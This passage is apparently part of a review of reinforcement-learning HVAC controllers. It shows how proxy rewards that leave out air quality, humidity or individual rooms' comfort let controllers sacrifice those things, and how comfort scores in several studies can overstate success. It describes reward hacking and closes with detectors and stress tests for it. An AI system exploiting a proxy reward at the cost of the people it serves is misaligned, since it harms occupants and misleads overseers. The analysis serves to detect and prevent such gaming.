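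If optimization settles at a state $s^*$, every ignored attribute $k$ ends up at its floor:

$$s_k^* = b_k$$

If any of the ignored attribute were left above the floor, the optimizer could trade it for more of a rewarded one. This is harmless when the floor is comfortable. A second theorem covers the case where it isn't. It requires that, for every level of welfare $u$, the set of possible states at least that good,

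$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\},$$

is closed and bounded, so that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Then, however low $u$ is, optimizing the proxy will eventually push welfare down to $u$ or below, provided the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without the condition, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

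Take two attributes, warmth $w$ and freshness $f$, with $w + f \le 0$ and $U = -e^{-w} - e^{-f}$. The less there is of either, the more each lost unit hurts. A controller rewarded only for warmth moves a cold, fresh building down this table:

| Warmth | Freshness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,026 |

The first step is a real improvement, so a designer who stopped checking there would conclude that the reward works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links the problem to principal–agent models from economics, in which an employer rewards what can be measured and gets less of what matters.

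A building only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. Warmth and fresh air compete in winter because the equipment has to heat the outdoor air it brings in. But few buildings run at the limit of their equipment, so most could provide more of both. The competition comes mainly from the energy term, since a controller can save energy by cutting fresh air.

The proofs also assume that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the proxy. This holds for saved energy until the equipment is off, but not for temperature, because a room already inside its comfort band doesn't score better by getting warmer. The theorem also assumes that the optimizer gets as close as possible to the best proxy score, but real controllers often stop well short of it.

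The minimum supply of fresh air makes the biggest difference to how stuffy a room can get. If six people work in a closed room of 180 cubic metres, and leaks replace a tenth of its air every hour, carbon dioxide would climb from 400 parts per million (ppm) to about 3,800 in eight hours, at the breathing rate that Guo and colleagues used for their test room. The room would be very stuffy, but the leaks would keep the level from ever exceeding about 6,600 ppm. Designers often set a higher minimum, such as the 20 percent minimum for the test room's damper.

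The unlimited loss in the second theorem therefore doesn't apply to buildings. The first result is more useful because it suggests that an ignored attribute will drift towards whatever minimum the equipment or the designer allows.

### Why closing the damper saves energy

If outdoor air at temperature $T_o$ makes up a share $x$ of the air passing through an air-handling unit, and the rest returns from the rooms at $T_r$, the mixture has the temperature

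$$T_m = x\,T_o + (1-x)\,T_r$$

Heating the mixture back to $T_r$ takes $\dot m\,c\,x\,(T_r - T_o)$ watts, where $\dot m$ is the mass of air per second and $c$ its heat capacity. With rooms at 21 °C, outside air at 0 °C and one cubic metre of air per second, a damper at 20 percent adds about 5 kilowatts to the heating compared with a closed one.

Hot weather has the same effect, and moisture can make it larger. Cooling a kilogram of outdoor air from 32 °C to 24 °C removes about 8 kilojoules. If the equipment also has to condense 5 grams of water from that air, it must remove another 12.5 kilojoules.

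On mild days, outdoor air can cool a warm building using little energy, which is why carbon dioxide fell as a side effect in the Berkeley test room. A reward based on temperature and energy therefore favors bringing in fresh air in spring and closing the damper in January and July, when people are also least likely to open a window. This exploit is derived from the reward formula.

Some controllers can exploit a comfort measure that leaves out air quality, because they also control ventilation. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), the controller chooses the temperature setpoints and a ventilation intensity between 0.3 and 0.5, but its reward includes only energy and thermal discomfort, so the lower limit of 0.3 is the only protection for air quality.

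Humidity is another common omission. The controller that Manjavacas and colleagues installed in the Madrid house read the humidity in every zone, and an analysis of its decisions ranked humidity among the main influences. But the reward had no humidity term, so a damp bedroom would have scored as well as a dry one at the same temperature. Showers with the bathroom door open sent bursts of moisture into neighbouring rooms, which the researchers had to add to their simulator. The controller wasn't exploiting the omission, because underfloor heating can't remove moisture.

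Adding a humidity term may solve only part of the problem. In their later simulations, Guo and colleagues penalized relative humidity above 60 percent, and changing the penalty's weight between 2 and 10 made little difference. They set no lower limit because indoor air is unlikely to be very dry in summer. If someone reused that reward in winter, the controller would incur no penalty for dry air.

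### A limit of 1,000 parts per million

A designer can instead keep air quality out of the reward and enforce it with a separate rule. Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, tested this in a simulated building of 1,200 cubic metres with 70 to 150 people. The learned controller sees only the room temperature and its distance from 22 °C, and it decides how much air at 12 °C to supply. Its reward is

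$$R = -(T - 22)^2$$

The comfort measure has no term for energy or air quality. In the first version, half of the supply air always came from outdoors, and carbon dioxide stayed below 910 ppm over a simulated day. With an ordinary on/off thermostat, carbon dioxide exceeded 1,300 ppm because the fan kept stopping.

The learned controller kept the air fresh only as a side effect of cooling. At the peak, the building had to lose about 70 kilowatts of heat, which took 5.8 cubic metres of cold air per second. Half of that was outdoor air, enough to hold carbon dioxide near 920 ppm with 150 people inside. If the same 150 people had needed half as much cooling, the controller would have halved the airflow. Carbon dioxide would then have approached 1,430 ppm, and the reward would not have changed.

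The second version calculates the fresh air that the occupants need:

$$\dot V_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{G\,N}{C_{\text{limit}} - C_{\text{out}}}$$

$G$ is the carbon dioxide each person breathes out, $N$ the number of people, $C_{\text{limit}}$ the limit of 1,000 ppm and $C_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor level of 400 ppm. For 150 people, the minimum flow of outdoor air is 2.5 cubic metres per second. If the controller sets a lower flow, the rule overrides it. The system brings in more than the minimum only when outdoor air holds less heat and moisture than indoor air.

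Cooling energy fell from 2,762 to 2,609 kilowatt-hours, or 5.5 percent, and carbon dioxide settled at about 1,000 ppm. Damavandi and colleagues say this version had the lowest carbon dioxide, but in their results the first version kept it lower. Fresh air had fallen to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result would predict, although here a hand-written rule made the cut, not the learned policy.

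Whether that is a loss depends on the limit. If 1,000 ppm is fresh enough, the first version was wasting energy. At a stricter limit of 800 ppm, the same people would need 3.75 cubic metres of fresh air per second, 50% more than at 1,000 ppm. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues favor a rule of this kind because it removes one weight from the reward and guarantees ventilation whatever the controller has learned.

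The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the rule's inputs, and the rule takes the number of people from a timetable. If 180 people came when the timetable listed 150, carbon dioxide would rise to about 1,120 ppm, though a sensor could correct for that. Carbon dioxide is also only a proxy for air quality. It tracks people's breath but not wildfire smoke or fumes from new furniture, so on a mild, smoky day the system could open the damper wide and lower the carbon dioxide reading while letting in smoke that made the air worse.

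An outside rule can also make learning harder. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an energy-storage system in which a lower-level controller corrected any action that broke a limit. The learning controller got too little feedback from these corrections, so the designers added penalties to its reward. Other designers make air quality one of the controller's own goals. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Control in Commercial Buildings* (2020) has a controller adjust the damper and each zone's air supply to maintain both temperature and carbon dioxide. If air quality and energy use go into one reward, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other.

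One of the two general remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to hold the ignored attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In a building, the learning controller would have to supply exactly as much fresh air as the baseline controller does, so it could not bring in extra outdoor air for free cooling on mild days. Treating the baseline's supply as a minimum would allow this.

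The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most good. This works only if the controller doesn't waste resources and changes conditions slowly relative to the time between reviews. A monthly review could catch mould in time, but carbon dioxide can build up in an afternoon, so it needs an automatic limit.

### The comfort of an average person

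Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to future work, but it also arises when a reward averages over people. Suppose half the people in an office have a predicted mean vote (PMV) of −1 and the other half +1. Their average PMV is zero, which gives a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) of 5 percent. Calculating PPD for each person first and then averaging gives 26 percent. A controller rewarded for lowering the PPD of the average PMV already receives its maximum reward, although about a quarter of the people are likely to be dissatisfied.

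For their simulated office, Yang and colleagues calculate the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) separately for people sitting, standing and walking in each zone, and then average over everyone present. This is better than averaging before calculating PPD. But they assume everyone wears the same clothing, so two people sitting in the same room always get the same PPD, even if one is in a suit and the other in a summer dress.

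A shared room can't suit everyone, even when the average vote is correct. Warming the office with votes of −1 and +1 by half a point moves the cold group to −0.5 and the warm group to +1.5, which raises average PPD from 26 to 31 percent. The middle temperature is the best available, and further improvement has to come from desk fans, small heaters or a different seating plan.

With a wider split, a controller can lower average PPD by making one group more comfortable at the other's expense. If the two groups are at −2 and +2, average PPD is 77 percent. Warming the room enough to raise both by one point puts them at −1 and +3, and the average falls to 63 percent. The warm group's PPD is already so high that the extra heat raises it by less than it lowers the cold group's. This is a calculation from the formula, and few real rooms are so divided, but it shows that averaging PPD across people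 doesn't always protect those who are worst off.

### How one room can carry the discomfort

Averaging over rooms can also concentrate discomfort. Suppose the reward for a seven-room house subtracts one point for each kelvin-hour of average violation and one for each unit of energy. A kelvin-hour of violation in a single room then lowers the reward by about 0.143 points. If keeping a room one kelvin warmer takes 0.1 units of energy an hour, the controller will heat it. If a corner bedroom with big windows takes 0.15, the best policy under this reward is to leave it unheated. If that bedroom settles 5 K below its limit, the reward is less than 0.04 points an hour higher than if it were kept at the limit, while whoever sleeps there bears all the discomfort.

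The cold bedroom in the simulated Madrid house may be such a case, since that reward also averages over seven zones and the other rooms had only minor violations.

The averages that Manjavacas and colleagues report for their pilot study fit a scaling in which one degree of average violation counts as much as 1,000 watts at equal weights. If the Madrid controller used the same scaling, with its weights of 0.75 on energy and 0.25 on comfort, a one-degree violation in one room counted only as much as about 48 watts. The reward also gives energy less weight when rooms are uncomfortable. With this scaling, that reduction cancels the penalty for a small violation once the heat pump draws about 670 watts, a tenth of the threshold under Sinergym's default constants.

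A large house could easily need that much power in a cold spell, so leaving the bedroom cold may have been the best policy under this reward. Another possible explanation is that the bedroom's valve was already fully open. All the heating circuits share one water temperature, so the controller could then have warmed the bedroom only by heating the water for the whole house. The controller may also have learned imperfectly. The bedroom was cold in the simulation, but the incentive to leave it cold is derived from the reward formula.

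Squaring each room's violation before averaging would reduce the problem. In the seven-room example, the corner bedroom would then be about 0.5 K too cold and the other rooms about 0.35 K.

### The worst room or the average person

A designer could also reward the controller on the worst room alone. To compare the rules, suppose nine people share a main office and one person has a corner office. Policy A keeps the main office at a PMV of 0 and the corner office at −2. Policy B keeps both at −0.7. If both use the same energy, the choice depends on how the reward combines people and rooms:

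| Reward based on | PPD under A | PPD under B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD of the average vote | 6% | 15% | A |
| Average PPD over people | 12% | 15% | A |
| Average PPD over rooms | 41% | 15% | B |
| PPD in the worst room | 77% | 15% | B |

A is defensible, since nine people are comfortable and only one is cold. But the same person is cold every day, and people in most offices would consider that unfair if they noticed. Averaging over rooms protects the person in the corner office here only because that room counts as much as the main office, and an empty meeting room would count just as much.

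The worst-room rule has a serious loophole of its own. Suppose a broken valve leaves a storeroom 5 K below its lower temperature limit whatever the controller does. Every other room can then fall to 5 K below its own limit without lowering the comfort score, and the controller saves energy by letting them. This follows from the formula. Leaving out empty rooms and rooms that the equipment can't heat would close the loophole, but someone would have to keep the list of excluded rooms up to date.

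A sensible compromise is to average comfort over people and add a temperature limit for every occupied room, enforced outside the reward like the limit on carbon dioxide. The average makes everyone's comfort count toward the reward, while the limit prevents the controller from sacrificing one person's comfort. As with fresh air, the controller may then keep the room that is most expensive to heat right at its limit, so the limit has to be a temperature that someone could work in all winter.

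### People whom the standard setting suits badly

Some groups of workers can also be consistently less comfortable than others. Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) found in *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort* that American offices are often too cold in summer and that women experience more of the discomfort.

Clothing is one likely reason. Guo and colleagues call a setpoint of 22 °C very common in American offices. At that temperature, with the air speed, humidity and activity used earlier for the typist, the PMV for someone in a jacket (1.0 clo) is about +0.1 and the PPD is 5 percent. For someone in light summer clothes (0.5 clo), the PMV is −0.8 and the PPD is about 19 percent.

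At 23.5 °C, the PPD would be about 8 percent for both groups, and the office would need less cooling. In an overcooled office, a controller that saves energy by letting the temperature rise in summer could make comfort more equal, even if its reward doesn't distinguish between occupants. In winter, the same controller saves energy by lowering the temperature, and people in lighter clothes are again the first to feel cold.

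## Comfort scores as evidence that a controller works

Papers on learned building controllers often report comfort and energy results together, such as comfort held 98 percent of the time and energy use down 35 percent. When the comfort figure comes from the same formula that trained the controller, it mainly shows that the training worked, rather than how comfortable the occupants were.

### What a score of 98.3 percent measures

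Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, report such a pair for a simulated five-zone office of 900 square metres. Every five minutes their controller sets room temperatures, airflows, dampers and the chiller. A layer in its neural network adjusts any command that the equipment couldn't physically carry out. The reward is

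$$R_t = -E_t - 0.3\sum_i \max(0,\; |\text{PMV}_{t,i}| - 0.5) - 0.2\,D_t + 0.1\,A_t$$

where $E_t$ is energy use, $D_t$ is peak power demand above a reference level and $A_t$ is a score for air quality. The sum runs over the zones. Comfort costs nothing while the predicted mean vote (PMV) stays between −0.5 and +0.5, and the headline result is the share of occupied time that it spent in exactly that range, 98.3 percent.

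A good PMV score rules out some failures. A controller that had learned badly, or had let PMV get much worse to save energy, would have scored lower. But a controller that exploited a fault in PMV would have scored just as well.

The comparison with the rule-based baseline is also uneven, because the baseline follows temperature limits and nobody tuned it for PMV. It was outside the PMV range for 487 hours a year, compared with 62 for the learned controller. The study assumes light summer clothing (0.5 clo), an activity of 1.1 met and still air all year. On those assumptions, a room at 22 °C and 50 percent humidity has a PMV of about −1.1, so it counts as a violation even in January, when people dressed for winter would find it close to neutral.

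It isn't clear how the controller reached its score either. Keeping the PMV within half a point of neutral would require room temperatures of roughly 24 °C to 27 °C, but the controller can't set rooms above 24 °C or supply air above 20 °C. Sunshine and body heat might make up the difference in summer, but that seems unlikely in winter, so the PMV calculation may have used inputs other than those the paper describes.

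The energy saving differs across the paper's analyses. A table of annual results gives 34.7 percent, a sensitivity test with what appear to be the same settings implies 19.5 percent, and a comparison of all the controllers under matched conditions implies 12 percent. Both lower figures fall outside the paper's confidence interval for the headline figure, 31.2 to 38.1 percent, which reflects differences among 50 training runs in one simulator.

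Hedayat and colleagues say that their results come from simulation and that tests in real buildings are still to come. In the pilot they outline, the comfort target is again a PMV within half a point of neutral for at least 95 percent of occupied hours.

### A day on which every controller passed

A comfort score can also be perfect because the test was too easy. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (June 2026), Bo Li and Chen Zhang used Google's simulator sbsim, which models a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, with 126 zones and up to about 125 people. The controller chooses two settings, the temperature of the supply air and the temperature of the hot water that warms it. Its reward is

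$$r = 0.2\,C - 0.4\,E - 0.4\,G$$

where $E$ is energy cost and $G$ is carbon emissions, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The comfort term $C$ lies between −1 and 0. It is zero when every occupied zone is within its temperature band.

Li and Zhang ran their test on a single mild day, 6 July 2023, with outdoor temperatures of 15 °C to 20 °C. They tested a controller that kept both settings at their lowest values all day, as well as the building's usual schedule and a standard soft actor-critic (SAC) learner.

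| Controller | Cost of the day | Saving | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's schedule | $41.27 | – | 0% |
| Standard SAC | $37.18 | 9.9% | 0% |
| SAC without the schedule's data | $35.57 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Both settings at minimum | $35.51 | 14.0% | 0% |

The controller in the last row has no intelligence, yet it saved more than the nearly 10 percent shown in the first two rows. A paper that reported only those two rows would have had a good result, because the saving came with no loss of comfort. Sunshine and the heat stored in the building kept the rooms between about 21 °C and 24 °C with almost no heating. Of the $35.51, all but 7 cents was for electricity, mostly for fans and pumps that the controller couldn't switch off.

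Because $C$ was zero for every controller in the table, the comfort term added nothing to any of their rewards. Changing its weight from 0.2 to 0.02 or 20 would not have changed their order. Comfort was not at risk that day, so the zeros are not evidence that the learner protected it. The rooms also may not have been equally comfortable, since one controller could have held them at 21 °C and another at 23.5 °C without either recording a violation.

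Giving comfort more weight could waste money. In one variant, Li and Zhang doubled the comfort weight to 0.4 and let the learner plan further ahead. The learner heated the building in advance and spent $38.49, even though the lowest settings produced no violations.

The standard learner missed the cheapest policy mainly because of its training data. Its memory started with 1,440 steps of the building's schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C during working hours. Starting with an empty memory instead removed 96 percent of the gap to the minimum. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions, which discourages it from always choosing an extreme.

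Li and Zhang limit the finding to cases where the example data come from a poor controller, the best settings lie at the edge of the permitted range, and comfort doesn't constrain the choice. They expect it to hold while the outdoor air is within about 5 to 10 K of the indoor setpoint. Once the difference exceeds 15 to 20 K, the boiler has to run to keep people warm and the lowest settings are no longer best. A clever controller could also save more if the fans could slow down or stop.

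Earlier results on the same simulator had suggested that the baseline schedule was easy to beat. Goldfeder and colleagues set out to measure both energy savings and comfort improvements, but they reported only the total reward, −167.5 for the schedule and −119.2 for SAC over two weeks in July, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from comfort. They also averaged another learner's actions over each week to get one fixed pair of settings per week. These fixed settings still beat the schedule in all four test periods from August to November, which they took as a sign that the schedule was inefficient.

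### What field trials have measured

Real buildings provide better evidence, but mostly about energy. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers covering 206 field tests. They judged that 71 percent of the papers used methods that could make the savings unreliable. For commercial buildings, weaker designs went with larger average energy savings:

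| Weaker design | Saving | Stronger design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a simulated baseline | 23% | Compared with a measured baseline | 17% |
| Controlled part of the building | 27% | Controlled the whole building | 13% |
| Lasted less than a week | 41% | Lasted at least a week | 15% |

The averages give longer tests more weight. Some rest on few tests (only four in the short group), and the reviewers removed tests with a weaker design from each successive row. They attribute the result in the last row to heat stored in buildings. A new controller takes over a building with warm walls and lets them cool, and the old controller has to reheat them after the trial. The same effect would inflate comfort scores, because people in a room with warm walls feel warmer than the air temperature suggests, and a five-day trial could end before anyone noticed the cold.

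Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, explained why testing a controller in only part of a building gives misleading results. They simulated five freezing days in Indiana, with an optimizing controller in a quarter of the building and ordinary control in the rest. The controller could let its zone drift by 1 °C while people were home and awake and by 2 °C otherwise, and it kept the zone at the lowest permitted temperature most of the time. Heating that zone cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18 percent. But heat leaked in from the warmer rooms next door, which cost $1.21 more to heat as a result. The true saving was 62 cents, or 1.5 percent of the building's bill, and the people in the controlled zone had a cooler room.

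When prices change slowly, the overstatement relative to the true saving is

$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat flows between the controlled zone and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it flows between the zone and the outdoors. In the example the ratio is 2, so the apparent saving is about three times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, the whole saving is fictitious. Of the 80 commercial papers in the review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none explicitly accounted for this heat. A comfort score that covers only the controlled zone has a similar gap, because it would miss neighbours whose radiators couldn't supply the extra heat.

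It is unknown how many of these trials asked people whether they were comfortable. The summary tables by Khabbazi and colleagues list each trial's building, equipment, length, objectives and outcomes, but not how the researchers measured comfort. Only 4 of the 104 entries name comfort as an objective. Two of these report a fall in temperature violations or in predicted dissatisfaction, and a third reports only that comfort improved. The fourth reports 23.1 percent less thermal dissatisfaction and higher energy use in an open-plan office, but doesn't specify whether people reported the dissatisfaction or a formula predicted it. Of the 206 tests, 45 took place in laboratories, which are typically unoccupied, so there may have been nobody to ask.

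The review's recommendations for future trials cover baselines, duration, costs and the details of the building, but not surveys of occupants. The omission is understandable in a paper about the business case for new controllers, but researchers could follow all of the advice and still not find out whether the occupants were comfortable.

Even a careful energy comparison is hard to interpret without a comfort measurement. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a trial in an occupied house in which model predictive control cut energy use by 18.1 percent and a learned controller cut it by 20.9 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. If the learned controller kept the house half a degree colder on average, that alone could explain the difference in savings.

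### Advice that a hotel logs but doesn't follow

Ali and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their evidence. They report that the simulator that trained their first hotel controller had learned correlations from the hotel's records rather than causes. The correlation between valve opening and energy use was 0.65 to 0.97 in the records but −0.19 in the simulator. A correction that forced energy use to respond in the right direction cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth of what it had been.

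In the simulator, comfort violations for one unit fell from 57.4 to 42.3 percent of the time, while energy use fell by about a tenth. Ali and colleagues treat this as a result about the simulator, not about the hotel. In another training run, the simulated rooms were more than 2 °C from their target for 11 to 51 percent of the steps. The comfort penalty stops growing at 2 °C, so the controller got no signal to bring them back.

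The controller trained in the simulator has been logging advice on 104 units in a real hotel since 19 September 2026, while the existing controls still operate the valves. In the early logs, it recommends opening valves further when rooms are warmer, as it should, but its advice for the small units in individual rooms swings between extremes. A broken energy meter has delayed the energy results.

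Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this controller's effect on comfort is not yet established, because no guest has slept in a room it cooled. They plan an active pilot next. Under the current rules, the system would automatically take control away from the controller once the measured violation rate reached 60 percent, so guests could have many warm nights without triggering that safeguard.

### Checks that could expose gaming

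The easiest check, which Li and Zhang recommend, is to report the result for a controller that does as little as possible. If that controller passes the comfort test, the test can't show that any other controller kept people comfortable. This check would have revealed the flaw in the comfort term in PIRS, which depended only on the weather and the calendar. In the hotels, it would mean scoring a valve that stays shut. The check only assesses the test, however. If the do-nothing controller fails, the day was demanding enough to be informative, but a more capable controller could still pass by warming only the corner with the thermometer.

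Researchers can also test a controller on a measure of comfort that was kept out of training, but they often withhold weather instead. Liebeskind and colleagues used separate test periods, which guard against controllers that only suit the weather they were tuned on. But they used kelvin-hours as both the training penalty and the reported score, so a fault in that measure would have affected the tuning and test periods equally. They would have needed a separate measure, such as air speed or surface temperatures, to catch such a fault.

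A measure withheld from training also stops being independent evidence if designers use it to adjust the controller. If they see poor readings from thermometers at people's desks, then change the reward and retrain until the readings improve, they have in effect trained the controller on those readings. They could avoid this by leaving a second set of thermometers unread until the end of the trial.

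Occupant surveys come closest to the definition of comfort as a state of mind, but they need more answers than a small trial can easily collect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a dissatisfaction rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 290 independent answers under each controller, and repeated answers from the same person count for less. People shouldn't know which controller is running, and each controller should run for at least a week at a time. In a building with a time constant of 20 hours, about 30 percent of a temperature difference remains a day after a switch, so if the controllers alternated daily, each one's scores would partly reflect the other's effects. Surveys also miss people who don't answer and problems that people don't notice, such as a slow rise in carbon dioxide.

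Ali and colleagues apply their principle, "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch", to energy. A separate statistical model, fitted only to days when the hotel's original controls were running, predicts how much energy the hotel would have used in a given day's weather. The saving is the difference between that prediction and the main meter's reading, and the learning controller supplies none of the inputs. At a second hotel, the model predicted total energy use over 46 days to within 0.07 percent. Over another 43 days it was off by 7.85 percent, because the hotel had started using more energy in similar weather. That error is more than half the average saving in the more reliable field trials, so independence from the controller doesn't guarantee accuracy.

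Comfort could be checked independently with thermometers that don't feed the controller, or with a survey that the tenants run. The controller couldn't alter these records, but it would still heat and cool the air around the thermometers. If an independent thermometer were in the path of a warm-air vent, the controller could bring it to the target temperature as easily as it could its own.

Automatic detectors are another possibility. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six, built for video games, simulated robots and other test environments. On 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, 78.4 percent of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7 percent of the hacking. One detector raises an alarm when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departs from its usual value, and another when the correlation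 between the two drops by more than 0.5. Both require the true reward, which no building can supply. A survey could stand in for it, but only as often as people answered. Other detectors look for unusual sequences of actions, and would flag a harmless new strategy as readily as a harmful one.

An evaluator stress test examines the comfort measure. The tester makes a change that shouldn't affect comfort, such as warming the thermometer with a lamp, and checks that the score stays the same. Then the tester makes a change that should affect comfort and checks that the score responds. In the office that Hedayat and colleagues simulated, one could change only the clothing and keep the same temperatures. At 25.5 °C, their assumptions give a PMV of about zero, a perfect score. For someone in a jacket (1.0 clo), the PMV is about +0.75, which is outside the permitted range. A room that passed all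 winter on the original score could therefore fail all winter on the new one, with the same controller. These figures come from the PMV formula, and the test takes minutes to run on stored data. But a stress test can only find faults that someone thinks to look for, and a controller in training tries far more combinations than a tester will.
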